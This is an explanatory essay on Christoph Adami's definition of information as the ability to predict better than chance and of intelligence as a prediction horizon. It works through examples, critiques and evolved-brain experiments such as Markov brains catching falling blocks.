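# Christoph Adami's definition of intelligence as prediction of the future

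## Information as the ability to predict better than chance

Christoph Adami, a physicist and evolutionary biologist at Michigan State University, defines intelligence by how far into the future a system can predict better than chance. This relies on his definition of information as whatever lets its holder predict better than chance. He means the definition of information mathematically, and he applies it to bacteria and viruses as well as to people.

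Adami trained as a physicist, with a Diplom in theoretical physics from Bonn and a doctorate from Stony Brook, according to Michigan State University. He is best known for Avida, a program in which self-copying pieces of code mutate and compete, so that researchers can watch evolution happen in a computer. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Information Theory of Life* (2015), he described a habit of jumping into other people's fields, where each new set of reviewers wants to know who he is. In his book *The Evolution of Biological Information* (Princeton University Press, 2024), he applies information theory to all of biology. The engineer Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 while working on how to send messages efficiently and accurately.

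### Entropy and information

Shannon's theory starts from uncertainty. Suppose a system X can be in various states x, each with a probability p(x). The entropy of X, in bits, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has log2 6, or about 2.58 bits. The logarithm makes these uncertainties add up. A coin and a die together have 12 possible states, and log2 12 = log2 2 + log2 6. Entropy is highest when all states are equally likely and falls to zero when one is certain.

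In *What is Information?* (2016), a paper for non-specialists that grew out of his blog, Adami defines information as a difference between two entropies. Let Y be a second system, which could be a thermometer, a brain or a genome. Write H(X|Y) for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows the state of Y. The information that Y holds about X is then

I(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

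If Y has no bearing on X, the two terms are equal, and anyone who guesses X from Y does no better than chance. If the difference is positive, knowing the state of Y changes the probabilities of X's states. This does not always lead to more correct guesses. A forecast that raises the chance of rain from 10 to 20 percent carries information, but the best single guess is still "dry". The quantity is also symmetric, since X holds as much information about Y as Y does about X. Adami therefore calls it a shared entropy, a correlation between two systems.

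Prediction in this sense need not concern the future, because the formula does not involve time. X can be the present location of a coffee shop, for example. *Predictability, complexity and learning* applies the formula to time by letting Y be the past and X the future. The drop in entropy is then the information that the past provides about the future.

Adami also uses a second formula, H_max − H(X), where H_max is the entropy when all states are equally likely. His example is a die secretly weighted so that it never lands on six. A gambler who suspects nothing has an uncertainty of log2 6. After many throws without a six, he settles on five equally likely faces, which lowers his uncertainty to log2 5, a gain of log2 (6/5), or 0.263 bits. This figure measures everything the gambler knows about the die beyond its number of faces, whatever the source, while I(X:Y) measures only what one particular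 source adds. Adami starts from the maximum because any uneven distribution already contains knowledge that somebody acquired. He admits that standard textbooks do not put it this way.

Adami insists that nobody should call entropy "information". Entropy is what one doesn't know; at most it is potential information. Because both are measured in bits, people say that a coin has a bit of information when they mean a bit of entropy. The 2016 paper partly blames Shannon for this confusion. In *Christoph Adami on How Information Makes Sense of Biology*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Mindscape, Adami told the physicist Sean Carroll that he suspected Shannon's co-author Warren Weaver was mostly responsible for mixing up the two terms.

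A genome can hold much less information than its capacity allows. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so its capacity is about six billion bits. Adami told Carroll that only some 8 percent of this, or roughly 500 million bits, is informative. The estimate is loose because, by his account, nobody has yet compared thousands of human genomes to make it more precise. The length of a genome is also a poor measure of its information. One amoeba has 200 times as much DNA as a human being, but Adami expects most of it to be either meaningless or extra copies of the same text, which add no information.

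### The lost keys

Adami's best illustration is a person looking for car keys. From experience, the keys are in her pocket 90 percent of the time, and otherwise they are in one of ten other places, each with a probability of 1 percent. He gave Carroll the set-up and the sign of the answer, and the arithmetic is short. Before she looks, her uncertainty is

H = −0.9 log2 0.9 − 10 × 0.01 log2 0.01 ≈ 0.80 bits.

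A stranger who knew only that there were eleven possible places would have an uncertainty of log2 11, or 3.46 bits. The difference between the stranger's uncertainty and hers, about 2.66 bits, is the information her experience gives her.

Now she checks the pocket. Nine times out of ten the keys are there, her uncertainty falls to zero, and she has gained 0.80 bits. One time in ten the pocket is empty. That leaves ten equally likely places and an uncertainty of log2 10 = 3.32 bits, so this outcome carries 0.80 − 3.32, or about −2.5 bits. Adami's term for the yield of a single outcome is "specific information", and here it is negative, because she is much less sure of where her keys are than she was a moment ago. Averaged over both outcomes, checking the pocket is still worth it:

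0.9 × 0.80 − 0.1 × 2.52 ≈ +0.47 bits.

The average can never fall below zero, but a single outcome can, without any error in the measurement. Finding the pocket empty tells her something true and useful, but it reduces her information because nearly all of her 2.66 bits consisted of an expectation that has just failed. Only 0.14 bits are left, from knowing that the pocket is ruled out. The example also shows that "better than chance" has no meaning until somebody has fixed what chance would be. Adami likewise says that one needs a prior, an assumption about what to expect, before one can count any information.

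### Information about what?

Since I(X:Y) relates two systems, we can't calculate how much information a text contains without specifying what it is supposed to be about. When Carroll asked about the Voynich manuscript, an old book in a script that no one can read, Adami answered that it is entropy for us until we know what we can predict with it. He said the same of a subway map of an unknown city, reasoning that the map is useless and that useless information is entropy.

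The claim holds if the two systems are the map and the city the traveler is in. She wants to predict that city's train lines, and a map that might belong to any city barely helps her do so, even though it matches some city perfectly well.

*Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (2013) discusses a book of random symbols, which the mathematician Richard Hamming had described as containing the most information of all. According to the paper, such a book contains a great deal of information about itself but need not contain any about the world. On this account, entropy is information, but about something unhelpful. Adami's ban is therefore partly a rule about words. The rule is sensible in biology because an organism has to cope with its surroundings and gains nothing from letters that carry information only about themselves.

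Adami gives the example of a virus replicating in a patient who then takes an antiviral drug. The virus's genome has not changed, but it has lost much of its information about how to replicate because the drug has changed the environment that the genome matched. Similarly, Adami says that his own genome would make wrong predictions under water, including about how to breathe.

Gupta and Adami (2016), in *Strong Selection Significantly Increases Epistatic Interactions in the Long-Term Evolution of a Protein*, looked for this in real viruses. They studied the HIV protease, an enzyme 99 amino acids long that the virus needs to mature, using sequences collected between 1998 and 2006 from treated and untreated patients. They lined up the sequences and compared them position by position. If every virus has the same amino acid at a position, selection has evidently removed the alternatives, and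 the position carries up to log2 20 = 4.32 bits of information. A position carries no information if all 20 amino acids are equally common there.

Counted this way, the protease from treated patients consistently held less information than the protease from untreated patients. But pairs of positions in the treated group became increasingly correlated over the years, and when Gupta and Adami included this shared information, the two groups had about the same total. They interpret this as the virus adapting by storing new information in combinations of amino acids.

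This supports the claim that a new environment changes the information a sequence carries. It does not capture the sudden loss in the thought experiment, because the method infers information from the variation among surviving viruses. On the day the drug arrives, every sequence is still unchanged, so the method would give the same figure as the day before. The number of viruses does collapse at once, and Gupta and Adami note that it falls to undetectable levels. Adami infers the immediate loss of information from the loss of fitness, meaning expected success in leaving offspring.

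### Prediction without a brain

The bacterium *E. coli* grows best at 37°C, the temperature inside a human body. Adami describes this as a prediction that its chemistry makes about where it will live, and if the prediction is wrong, the bacterium grows more slowly. But calling this a prediction may add nothing to saying that the bacterium fits its environment, since a key fits its lock without predicting it.

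The response of *E. coli* to warming is better evidence for the word "predict". In *A Shift to Human Body Temperature (37°C) Rapidly Reprograms Multiple Adaptive Responses*, Gant Kanegusuku, Stankovic and colleagues (2021) moved cultures from 23°C to 37°C with a constant supply of air, so oxygen never ran short. Within the first hour, the cells turned down genes for breathing oxygen and turned up genes for resisting acid. Both changes had faded four hours after the shift. In nature, though, sudden warmth often means that the bacterium has entered a host, and oxygen soon runs short in the gut.

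Evolution can undo the link if temperature and oxygen stop being correlated, according to the review *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, so it does not seem to be a fixed quirk of the chemistry. A stored correlation with the environment should behave this way. The anticipation is far from perfect. When Gant Kanegusuku and colleagues acidified the cultures, the warmed cells survived worse than those kept at 23°C, despite their acid-resistance genes.

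Adami explains how such correlations get into a genome by analogy with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that measures the speed of gas molecules approaching a door and creates order by letting only the fast ones through. In evolution, random mutations take the place of the molecules. Organisms with harmful mutations leave fewer offspring and those with helpful ones leave more, so the mutations that remain amount to measurements of the environment. He concludes that the information in a population's genomes must rise on average, but he grants exceptions, since the environment can change, the reshuffling of genes can destroy information, and harmful mutations sometimes get through.

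In *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, Adami (2011) compares 33 *E. coli* genes for transfer RNA, a molecule that cells need for building proteins. At position 28, 17 of the 33 have the letter C, so guessing C is right about half the time, instead of the quarter expected by chance. Anyone who knows the letter at position 28 can also predict the letter at position 42 with certainty, because the two must pair up for the molecule to fold properly, and selection removes organisms in which they don't.

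In the conversation with Carroll, Adami called information and fitness "almost the same thing" and said that in digital organisms the logarithm of fitness and the measured information nearly coincide. An example from his book shows why the two might diverge. When a caterpillar bites a cotton plant, the plant releases a scent specific to that kind of caterpillar, and a wasp uses the scent to pick the kind in which its eggs can develop. In a note on the book, *Christoph Adami's "The Evolution of Biological Information"* (2024), he puts the signal at about a third of a bit, enough to raise the wasp's correct choices from 50 to about 80 percent. A full bit would make every choice correct. But a sharper sense of smell takes resources to build, and Adami would bet, though he says nobody has proved it, that improvement beyond 80 percent is not worth those resources.

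Adami is more cautious in the 2011 review than in the podcast. He points out that an animal that knows its route by heart can do very well even when its sensors and movements share little information, because it is steering from memory. He concludes that no general formula ties such measures of information directly to fitness. His later experiments on evolved brains accordingly measure the information a brain holds beyond its current sensor readings.

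### Is it subjective?

Carroll, who agrees with Adami but said he was playing devil's advocate, raised the worry that if information is an agent's ability to predict, it sounds "a little subjective", and not like something out there in the world. Adami called this the most important question one can ask about information. He answered that information is always contextual and never absolute, and gave the example of the virus and the drug.

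The reply is that information is indeed relative, but to an environment rather than to anyone's opinion. The virus has no opinions, and the drug makes it poorly suited to the patient whether or not anyone is watching. The probabilities don't have to be beliefs either. For a genome, they can be the frequencies of letters across a population.

Adami's own paper provides material for a harder version of the worry. He writes that entropy is "in the eye of the beholder". A tossed coin has 1 bit of entropy if only heads and tails count. If it also matters which of four compass quadrants the face points toward, the same coin has eight states and 3 bits, and one could keep adding states by considering its temperature and molecules. He quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, for whom entropy is a property of the experiments we choose to perform, not of the physical system. Yet Adami also holds that information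 is real, even though it is the difference between two entropies that both depend on the beholder.

The coin example shows that the amount of information is a matter of fact only once someone has specified what is to be predicted. Suppose somebody glimpses heads and nothing else. Her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0 in the two-state game and from 3 bits to 2 in the eight-state game. She gains one bit either way, because her uncertainty about the quadrant doesn't change and so cancels out. But glimpsing only the quadrant gives her two bits in the eight-state game and none in the two-state game. The formula leaves open what to predict, but Adami can specify this for a living thing, since the relevant predictions are about whatever affects its survival and its offspring.

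## Intelligence as how far ahead one can predict

Adami defines intelligence by how far ahead one can predict, which adds time to his definition of information. His wording has varied, and he usually hedges it.

### How Adami puts it

In *Robots with instincts* (2015), a Nature commentary on robots that recover from damage, Adami wrote that intelligence is "by some accounts" the same thing as the ability to predict the future. He added that "it can be argued" that an organism or machine is more intelligent the further ahead it can predict accurately. Both phrases are hedges, but he went on to rank microbes, squirrels and humans by this definition.

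In 2023 Adami returned to the subject in *The Elements of Intelligence*, a column in the journal Artificial Life. He doubts that anyone will find a single universal definition. He proposes that intelligence is a biological or computational trait that lets its bearer reduce its uncertainty about the world "both in time and space". The bearer then uses what it has learned to beat competitors, help allies and get resources without coming to harm, but the definition includes no measure of how far ahead the bearer can predict.

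In the 2024 interview, Adami again described intelligence in terms of distance, asking Carroll to think of it as a "temporal radius", the range in time over which one can predict better than chance. A plainer name for it is the prediction horizon. Beating chance is a looser standard than the accurate prediction required in the article. A forecaster who is right 51 percent of the time about an event with even odds beats chance but would hardly count as accurate.

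In the acknowledgments of his 2024 book, Adami thanks the computer engineer Jeff Hawkins, whose *On Intelligence* changed how he thought about the brain. Hawkins's book describes the brain's cortex as a memory that constantly predicts what it will sense next. The two also spent a weekend in 2007 discussing Hawkins's theory, but Adami doesn't say that he took the temporal radius from Hawkins. Blaise Agüera y Arcas gives prediction an even larger role, arguing in a 2025 book from Antikythera that it may explain life as well as intelligence.

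### From bacteria to planetary orbits

Bacteria are at the bottom of Adami's scale. *E. coli* swims toward higher concentrations of sugar, which amounts to predicting where food will be within about a second. A hunting animal has to predict where its prey will be in about ten seconds. Squirrels (in the article) and chipmunks (in the interview) store food for the winter, months ahead. Humans can anticipate some events millions of years away, and Adami gave Carroll the example of a planet's orbit in 100 million years.

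The article restricts the human record to domains that largely "do not involve the actions of people". That is a big restriction, since it excludes wars, prices and elections. Adami also mentioned global warming to Carroll, but as a conditional forecast that we may be in big trouble if we don't do anything. This is consistent with the restriction because someone can make that prediction without knowing what people will do.

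The planets are a less secure example than they look, because the inner planets move chaotically, as the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989. An error of 15 meters in the Earth's position today grows, over 100 million years, to about the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Nobody can predict where on its orbit the Earth will be by then, though its average distance from the Sun should barely change. Whether 100 million years lies within the human horizon therefore depends on what one wants to predict about the planet.

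It is unclear who does the predicting when a squirrel stores nuts for winter. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels in bare cages on liquid food. When he first gave them nuts, they went through the motions of burying them in the solid floor. They had never seen a winter or a buried nut, so the information about winter must have been in their genes. *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents* summarizes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's classification, in which "Darwinian" creatures have hard-wired reactions, "Skinnerian" creatures learn reactions during their lives, "Popperian" creatures predict the outcomes of their actions, and "Gregorian" creatures use knowledge from their predecessors. Adami places squirrels and astronomers on one scale, although a squirrel burying its first nut is Darwinian in this respect and an astronomer is Gregorian.

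It is also hard to say how far ahead the squirrel predicts. Adami evidently counts the six months or so between storing a nut and eating it. But winter will follow summer for as long as the Earth's axis is tilted, and in that sense the prediction encoded in the squirrel's genes will still be correct thousands of years from now.

Adami attributes much of humans' ability to predict far ahead to writing and mathematics, which let people build on what others have learned. But then the ability belongs to a person together with recorded knowledge, rather than to the person alone. Someone born before the invention of writing may have had as good a brain as any astronomer but been unable to predict nearly as far ahead. Most people would say that person was just as intelligent as the astronomer but knew less.

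### The argument from survival

Adami's case for tying intelligence to prediction comes from evolution. He starts from the premise that the world is uncertain and that organisms do better if they can anticipate it. *Self-Organisation of Prediction Models* goes further and treats prediction as a necessary condition for life, on the ground that no known organism lacks the ability. This is true if a bacterium's preference for 37°C counts as a prediction, though using the word that broadly makes the premise less informative. Organisms can also survive uncertainty without forecasting, as a tortoise does with a shell that helps against many kinds of attacker.

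The next premise, that prediction needs information, is true by Adami's definition of information. He concludes in the column that intelligence is an evolutionary response to uncertain environments, and that its primary purpose is to increase fitness.

Even if all of this is true, it supports using information but doesn't explain why a prediction about next year should count for more than one about the next second. Lo and Zhang (2021), in *The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory*, also judge intelligence by what advances fitness. In their work, limited memory evolves in changing environments, and not only because remembering uses resources. Old experience misleads once the world has changed, and long-range forecasts based on it should suffer in the same way, so predicting further ahead does not always increase fitness.

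The main reason to measure intelligence by how far ahead one can predict is that doing so ranks bacteria below squirrels and squirrels below people, which looks right. That is some support, but it comes from a handful of cases that Adami chose himself.

### The five elements

The column divides intelligence into five elements: categorization, memory, prediction, learning and representation. Adami takes sensors and muscles as given and considers only what happens in the brain between them.

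Categorization sorts continuous impressions into a manageable number of categories. A brain needs to distinguish a chair from a stool only when something depends on the difference. Some categories are innate, such as the one behind certain birds' fear of red. Memory keeps earlier experience available for comparison. Learning adjusts how likely the brain is to choose each response, based on how earlier choices turned out. Representation is the information a brain holds about the world beyond what its sensors show at that moment.

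In his book, Adami adds planning to the list. One of his examples is the scrub jay, which avoids hiding food while other jays are watching because they would steal it.

In the column, prediction is one of several elements of intelligence, but in the interview it is all of intelligence. The two accounts are compatible if the other elements serve prediction, and they mostly do. Categories determine what there is to predict, memory and representation supply the evidence, and learning improves the predictions. The prediction horizon would then measure the combined effect of these elements, much as a car's lap time reflects its engine, tires and driver.

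Planning fits less well, because a jay could foresee the theft perfectly and still hide the nut. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions and sees much merit in predictive ability, but objects that it fails to explain how predictions relate to behavior and benefit. He therefore adds "gainability", the ability to gain from one's predictions. Adami's column already includes a similar condition, that the organism must use its information to succeed, so Chen's objection applies much more strongly to the temporal radius than to the column.

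The column also covers space, which the radius leaves out, so knowing where things are at present adds nothing to a person's horizon.

### How far does "better than chance" reach?

Neither the article nor the interview contains a formula for the horizon. A made-up example, which is not Adami's, shows what one would need. Suppose the weather is either wet or dry, and each day has a 90 percent chance of being like the day before. Wet and dry days are equally common in the long run, so a person who knows nothing has 1 bit of uncertainty about any given day. Someone who has seen today's weather can predict that it will be the same n days from now, and will be right with probability

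p = (1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2.

The 0.8 is the 90 percent chance of staying the same minus the 10 percent chance of changing. Today's weather then provides this much information about day n:

I = 1 + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2 (1 − p).

| Days ahead | Chance that the weather is the same as today | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 30 | 50.06% | 0.000001 |

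The information shrinks by roughly a third with each further day and never reaches zero. Taken literally, the definition therefore gives an infinite horizon to anyone who sees today's weather, because they can predict the weather even a thousand years from now better than chance. A finite horizon requires choosing a threshold. The horizon is 4 days with a minimum of 0.1 bits, 9 days with 0.01 bits, and 14 days with 0.001 bits. Adami's word "accurate" in the 2015 article implies some threshold, but he doesn't give a value.

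A more serious problem is that the horizon depends on how predictable the subject is, as well as on who is predicting it. Suppose the chance that a day's weather is like the previous day's rises from 90 to 99 percent. At a threshold of 0.1 bits, the horizon increases from 4 days to 49, although the forecaster is no cleverer and still only looks at the current weather. A fair comparison would give everyone the same thing to predict, but Adami's scale compares bacteria tracking sugar with humans tracking planets, so part of the gap between them is due to how predictable planets are.

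### Almanacs, cats and dark rooms

A printed almanac can give the dates of eclipses correctly for centuries. Its contents are correlated with the sky, which is all that Adami's definition of information requires, so if intelligence depended only on how far ahead one can predict, the almanac would be more intelligent than most of its readers. Adami credits *E. coli* with a prediction about temperature that evolution encoded in its genome, even though the genome changes about as little during one bacterium's life as a printed page does. This weakens the reply that the almanac's intelligence belongs to the astronomers who did the calculations.

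The formula deals better with some trivial forecasts. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is correct but carries almost no information, because there was almost no uncertainty to remove. This holds only if the chance baseline already includes the known pattern of sunrises. If one starts instead from the maximum entropy, as Adami often does, rising and not rising count as equally likely, and the forecast carries nearly a full bit. The formula also doesn't exclude "January will be colder than July in Chicago in the year 3000", which does better than a guess made without a calendar but takes little intelligence to make.

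Animals that are expert at short-range prediction score low on this measure. A cat that catches a chipmunk has predicted its movements about ten seconds ahead, while the chipmunk was preparing for winter. Judged by these two feats, the chipmunk is more than a million times as intelligent as the cat. The cat's prediction is far more detailed, and the cat has to keep revising it as the chipmunk dodges, but the horizon doesn't measure either. In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens also link intelligence to prediction but emphasize accuracy. They understand intelligent behavior as adaptive control in changing environments where information is limited, which fits the cat much better.

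The dark room is an old puzzle for theories in which brains try to minimize surprise. An agent that wanted only to avoid surprise could apparently go into a dark, silent room and stay there. Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark argue in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what kind of creature the agent is. An animal built to expect food and movement would find prolonged hunger in the dark very surprising, so it has reason to leave.

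Adami doesn't claim that brains minimize surprise, but the dark room is also a problem for measuring intelligence only by how far ahead one can predict, because its occupant can predict what it will see for as long as it stays. If prediction is measured as a drop in entropy, the occupant scores zero, since an unchanging view leaves no uncertainty to remove. Adami's 2011 review discussed a measure with this property, called "predictive information", which researchers had applied to robots. It reaches its maximum when a robot's movements at one moment perfectly predict what its sensors pick up at the next, and a robot in the dark would score zero. But this measure doesn't solve the problem if the room has a lamp that switches on and off every minute. An occupant who has learned the rhythm gets a full bit about the lamp's state at any future moment, however distant, so it has an infinite horizon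 after learning one trivial fact.

### What fitness can settle

Adami's best reply is in his column, where he says intelligence exists to increase fitness. An animal that stays in the room with the lamp starves, so its perfect forecasts don't increase its fitness. The almanac doesn't reproduce or use its eclipse dates. The cat's ten-second forecasts do increase its fitness, because it depends on them for food.

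Fitness can supply the missing threshold. In the example of wet and dry weather, suppose an animal must decide whether to build a shelter for a particular day. If the effort of building harms the animal 60 percent as much as rain would, building is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 60 percent. After a wet day, the chance of rain is still 60.5 percent a week later and drops to 58.4 percent on the eighth day. Beyond seven days, today's weather makes no difference to what the animal should do, so its useful horizon is seven days. If building does 80 percent as much harm as rain, the horizon is two days. This gives a definite horizon without an arbitrary number of bits, but the horizon now depends on how hard it is to build a shelter, so the same brain has a longer one when twigs are plentiful.

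The almanac is not fully ruled out either, because printers reissue accurate almanacs and drop inaccurate ones, which is a kind of selection. Adami would presumably answer that people do the copying and the almanac only benefits from it. That seems fair, but a virus also relies on its host's machinery to copy itself, and he still speaks of a virus's information and fitness.

The example of the planets is harder to defend, because nobody's number of children depends on a planet's orbit in 100 million years. If only predictions that affect fitness count, Adami loses his most impressive example of human intelligence, and the human horizon shrinks to the range of predictions about things like global warming. If all predictions count, the almanac and the lamp are counterexamples again. He could say that forecasting orbits is a by-product of general abilities, such as reasoning and learning from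 others, which evolved because they improved fitness in other ways. This is plausible, but intelligence would then consist of those abilities, and the long horizon would only be a sign of them.

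## World models in brains that evolved

An animal senses only a small part of the present. To anticipate a predator that has gone behind a tree, its brain must hold information about the world that its senses aren't currently supplying. Adami therefore connects prediction to world models. In his 2011 review, he suggested that brains form abstract representations and use them to predict the world far beyond the immediate future. In the Nature commentary, he added planning, which requires a model of the world accurate enough for the brain to try out actions mentally before choosing one.

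A brain could hold information about a hidden predator without being able to rehearse an escape. Adami and his colleagues' experiments on evolved brains measure this kind of information but hardly examine whether the brains can rehearse actions.

### Measuring a representation

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure of how much a brain represents. Let E be the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors and M the state of the rest of the brain. The obvious candidate, the information I(E:M) that the brain and the environment share, would be high even for a digital camera, because its internal state matches the scene in front of it point for point. Neither a camera nor a brain that merely passes on its sensor readings adds anything to its input.

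The remedy is to assume that one already knows the sensor readings and to count only what the brain's state adds to them:

R = H(E|S) − H(E|M,S).

Here H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the world that remains when only the sensors' states are known, and H(E|M,S) is what remains when the states of the rest of the brain are known too. If a block moves left or right with equal probability and has just passed out of sight, the blank sensors leave 1 bit of uncertainty about its direction. R is then 1 bit if a node in the brain has stored the direction correctly, 0.53 bits if the node is right nine times out of ten, and zero if it only copies the blank sensors.

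R can be larger than the information in the brain alone. Suppose a lamp is on the left or the right, and then either switches sides or stays put, all with equal chances. The brain remembers only where the lamp was, and the sensors show only where it is now. Neither is enough to tell whether the lamp moved, but together they are, so R is one bit even though I(E:M) is zero. This seems reasonable for an animal, which normally has its senses available, but it means that R measures the information a memory adds to what the sensors provide, not the information it contains by itself.

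The formula doesn't fully rule out the camera either. It removes only what the sensors currently show, so a camera with its lens cap on and yesterday's photograph of the room in its memory would score well. Marstaller and colleagues also want a representation to serve the system's goals, so they checked whether R rises with fitness.

### How a Markov brain evolves

Most of the brains in these experiments are Markov brains, which *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail. In the simplest version, a Markov brain is a set of nodes that are each on or off, plus gates that read some nodes at one time step and set nodes at the next. A gate with three inputs and two outputs has a table with eight rows, one for each input pattern, and four columns, one for each output pattern. Each entry is the probability of that output given that input. If every row has one 1 and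 the rest zeros, the gate is deterministic, like an AND gate. A node turns off unless a gate switches it on again, so a brain can remember something only through a loop, such as a gate that reads a node and writes back to it.

A genome encodes all this as a long sequence of numbers from 0 to 255. The program reads the sequence until it finds 42 followed by 213, which marks the start of a gate. The next numbers specify how many inputs and outputs the gate has, which nodes it connects, and the entries of its table. A random pair of numbers has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of being a start pair, so Marstaller and colleagues inserted four of them into the 5,000 random numbers of each initial genome.

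When a genome was copied, each number had a 0.5 percent chance of being replaced with a random one. The genome also had a 5 percent chance of gaining a duplicate of a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers, and a 2 percent chance of losing such a stretch. Selection depended only on how often a brain succeeded, without specifying what it should remember. Each brain's score was multiplied by 1.1 for every success and divided by 1.1 for every failure, and its expected number of copies was proportional to the result. Over 80 trials, a perfect brain would score about 2,000 times as much as one that succeeded half the time.

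### Catching small blocks

In the task used by Marstaller and colleagues, blocks fall one at a time through a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join. Each block moves one square down and one square sideways per step. The agent moves along the bottom row and has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. Its four sensors point straight up, with a gap of two squares in the middle, and five of the eight patterns they can detect are ambiguous. The agent therefore has to compare readings from at least two moments to tell what is falling and where it will land.

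Marstaller and colleagues tested every brain on all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. They evolved populations of 100 for 10,000 generations, with 200 runs for Markov brains and 200 for artificial neural networks, which compute with weighted sums instead of logic tables. Both types had 16 nodes and wiring that could evolve.

Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 of their 200 runs. No neural network did, though the best handled 77 of the 80 blocks correctly. Average R rose over the generations in both types, but it rose further in Markov brains. Among the final Markov brains, those with higher R tended to be fitter (rank correlation 0.55), while the neural networks showed no significant correlation (−0.10).

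The result for neural networks fits poorly with the idea that fitness depends on representation. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that weighted sums make it harder for a network to form memories. But a network that gets 77 out of 80 right, in a task that they say requires memory, must be storing something. Some of that may not show up in R, because they rounded each internal node to 0 or 1 before calculating R. They argue that this doesn't bias R, but such rounding can only discard information about the world.

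The neural networks were still improving when the runs ended, and a mutation affects a network's weight very differently from an entry in a Markov brain's logic table, so the comparison doesn't show that Markov brains are better in general.

Marstaller and colleagues calculated R for the present and for up to three steps back, and it peaked at two steps back. They didn't calculate it for future steps, but a block's size and direction stay the same throughout its fall, so a brain that has stored them also has information about the landing. The prediction horizon in this world is at most 20 steps.

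### Remembering the way through a maze

Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, used a maze in which remembering a single bit helps. Their animats, simulated creatures with 12-node brains, had to pass through a series of walls, each with one door in a random place. A beacon in every doorway showed whether the next door was to the right. The signal vanished once the animat left the doorway, so the animat had to remember it to use it.

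Edlund and colleagues evolved 300 animats for 50,000 generations in each of 64 runs. They changed the maze every 100 generations so that no population could adapt to a particular one, and tested the evolved animats on ten new mazes. In the most successful run, the animats began to use memory around generation 15,000, and the final animat scored 88 percent of the maximum. Disabling its nodes one at a time showed that it relied on a single internal node as memory. In a run that reached 74 percent, the memory node encoded a default prediction that the next door would be to the left, and the beacon changed it only when the door was to the right. According to Edlund and colleagues, no animat can exceed 70 percent without using the beacon.

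They also compared fitness with six measures of what goes on in the brain. One was a version of predictive information that links sensor readings to the next movement, instead of a movement to the next sensor readings:

I_pred = H(A_t+1) − H(A_t+1|S_t),

where S_t is the state of the sensors at one time step and A_t+1 is the state of the motors at the next. Despite its name, this doesn't measure how well the animat predicts the world. It measures how well someone who sees the sensors can predict the animat's next move. In the block experiment the predictive information of Markov brains fell, after an initial rise, as their fitness increased, a sign that they were acting more from memory.

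| Measure | What it captures | Rank correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information of the main complex | Extra uncertainty about the previous state of the most integrated group of nodes, for someone who sees its parts only separately | 0.94 |
| Atomic integrated information | The same for the whole network, split into single nodes | 0.78 |
| Integration | How strongly the nodes' states are correlated at one moment | 0.78 |
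| Predictive information | How well the sensors predict the next movement | 0.63 |
| Synergistic information | What the network carries from one step to the next beyond what single nodes carry | 0.55 |
| Total information | Everything the network carries from one step to the next | 0.34 |

All six correlations are statistically significant, but some of their strength may come from a gap between two groups of runs. Most runs in which the brains learned to use the beacon scored above 70 percent, while the rest scored below about 60 percent. The measure with the strongest correlation also covers only how a brain's nodes depend on each other, not how they relate to the outside world. Edlund and colleagues note that it could be high in a dreaming brain. A high value may indicate that a brain combines memory with its senses, but it doesn't show how far ahead the brain predicts.

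In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) tested the role of memory more directly by varying how much of it the task required. They used four versions of the block task, with 50 runs of 60,000 generations each. In the easiest version, an animat could tell the two sizes of block apart from a single sensor reading, while in the hardest it had to combine readings from at least three moments. Integration increased more when the task required more memory. But the animats had only four internal nodes, and Albantakis and colleagues attribute the increase partly to this shortage, since a brain with plenty of nodes could keep its functions separate.

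### Judging the length of a tone

A brain's expectations can also mislead it. In a later experiment, the psychologist Devin McAuley had students listen to a steady rhythm of beeps, one of them at a higher pitch, and say whether that one was longer or shorter than the others. They judged it shorter when it came slightly early and longer when it came late, even though it was the same length as the others.

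Adami's blog post *What gets your attention?* (2024) describes how he, McAuley and Ali Tehrani-Saleh evolved Markov brains for this task. They took the best brain from each of 50 runs. Each had one node for hearing, one for answering and 14 for computing, and most learned to do the task perfectly in under 2,000 generations. Slower rhythms were harder for them, as Weber's law predicts, because the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the size of what is being judged. During evolution, every tone had started on the beat. When the researchers then played early and late tones, the brains made the same mistakes as the students.

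The sequence of states each brain went through revealed the reason. Suppose the standard tone lasts five time units, and the brain hears one that lasts six but starts two units early. It ends at unit four, exactly when a four-unit tone on the beat would have ended. The brain ends up in the same state as it would after the shorter tone, and answers "short". The brains were ignoring when tones began. The start time had never varied, so it had no entropy, and a brain could gain no information from it.

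This fits Adami's account of information very well, but it is less convincing as an explanation of human hearing. People have heard many sounds that start off the beat, so they have had reason to attend to beginnings. Adami concedes in the same post that a model can match behavior without revealing what happens in real life.

### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought AI research was wrong to center on representations. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he proposed building robots from components that each connect perception directly to action, and reported that such robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Marstaller and colleagues reply that these robots can only handle problems that need no past information or knowledge of context, and that the approach had stalled in the 20 years since. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, had already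 argued that a creature can do a startling amount without concepts, but that there is a limit.

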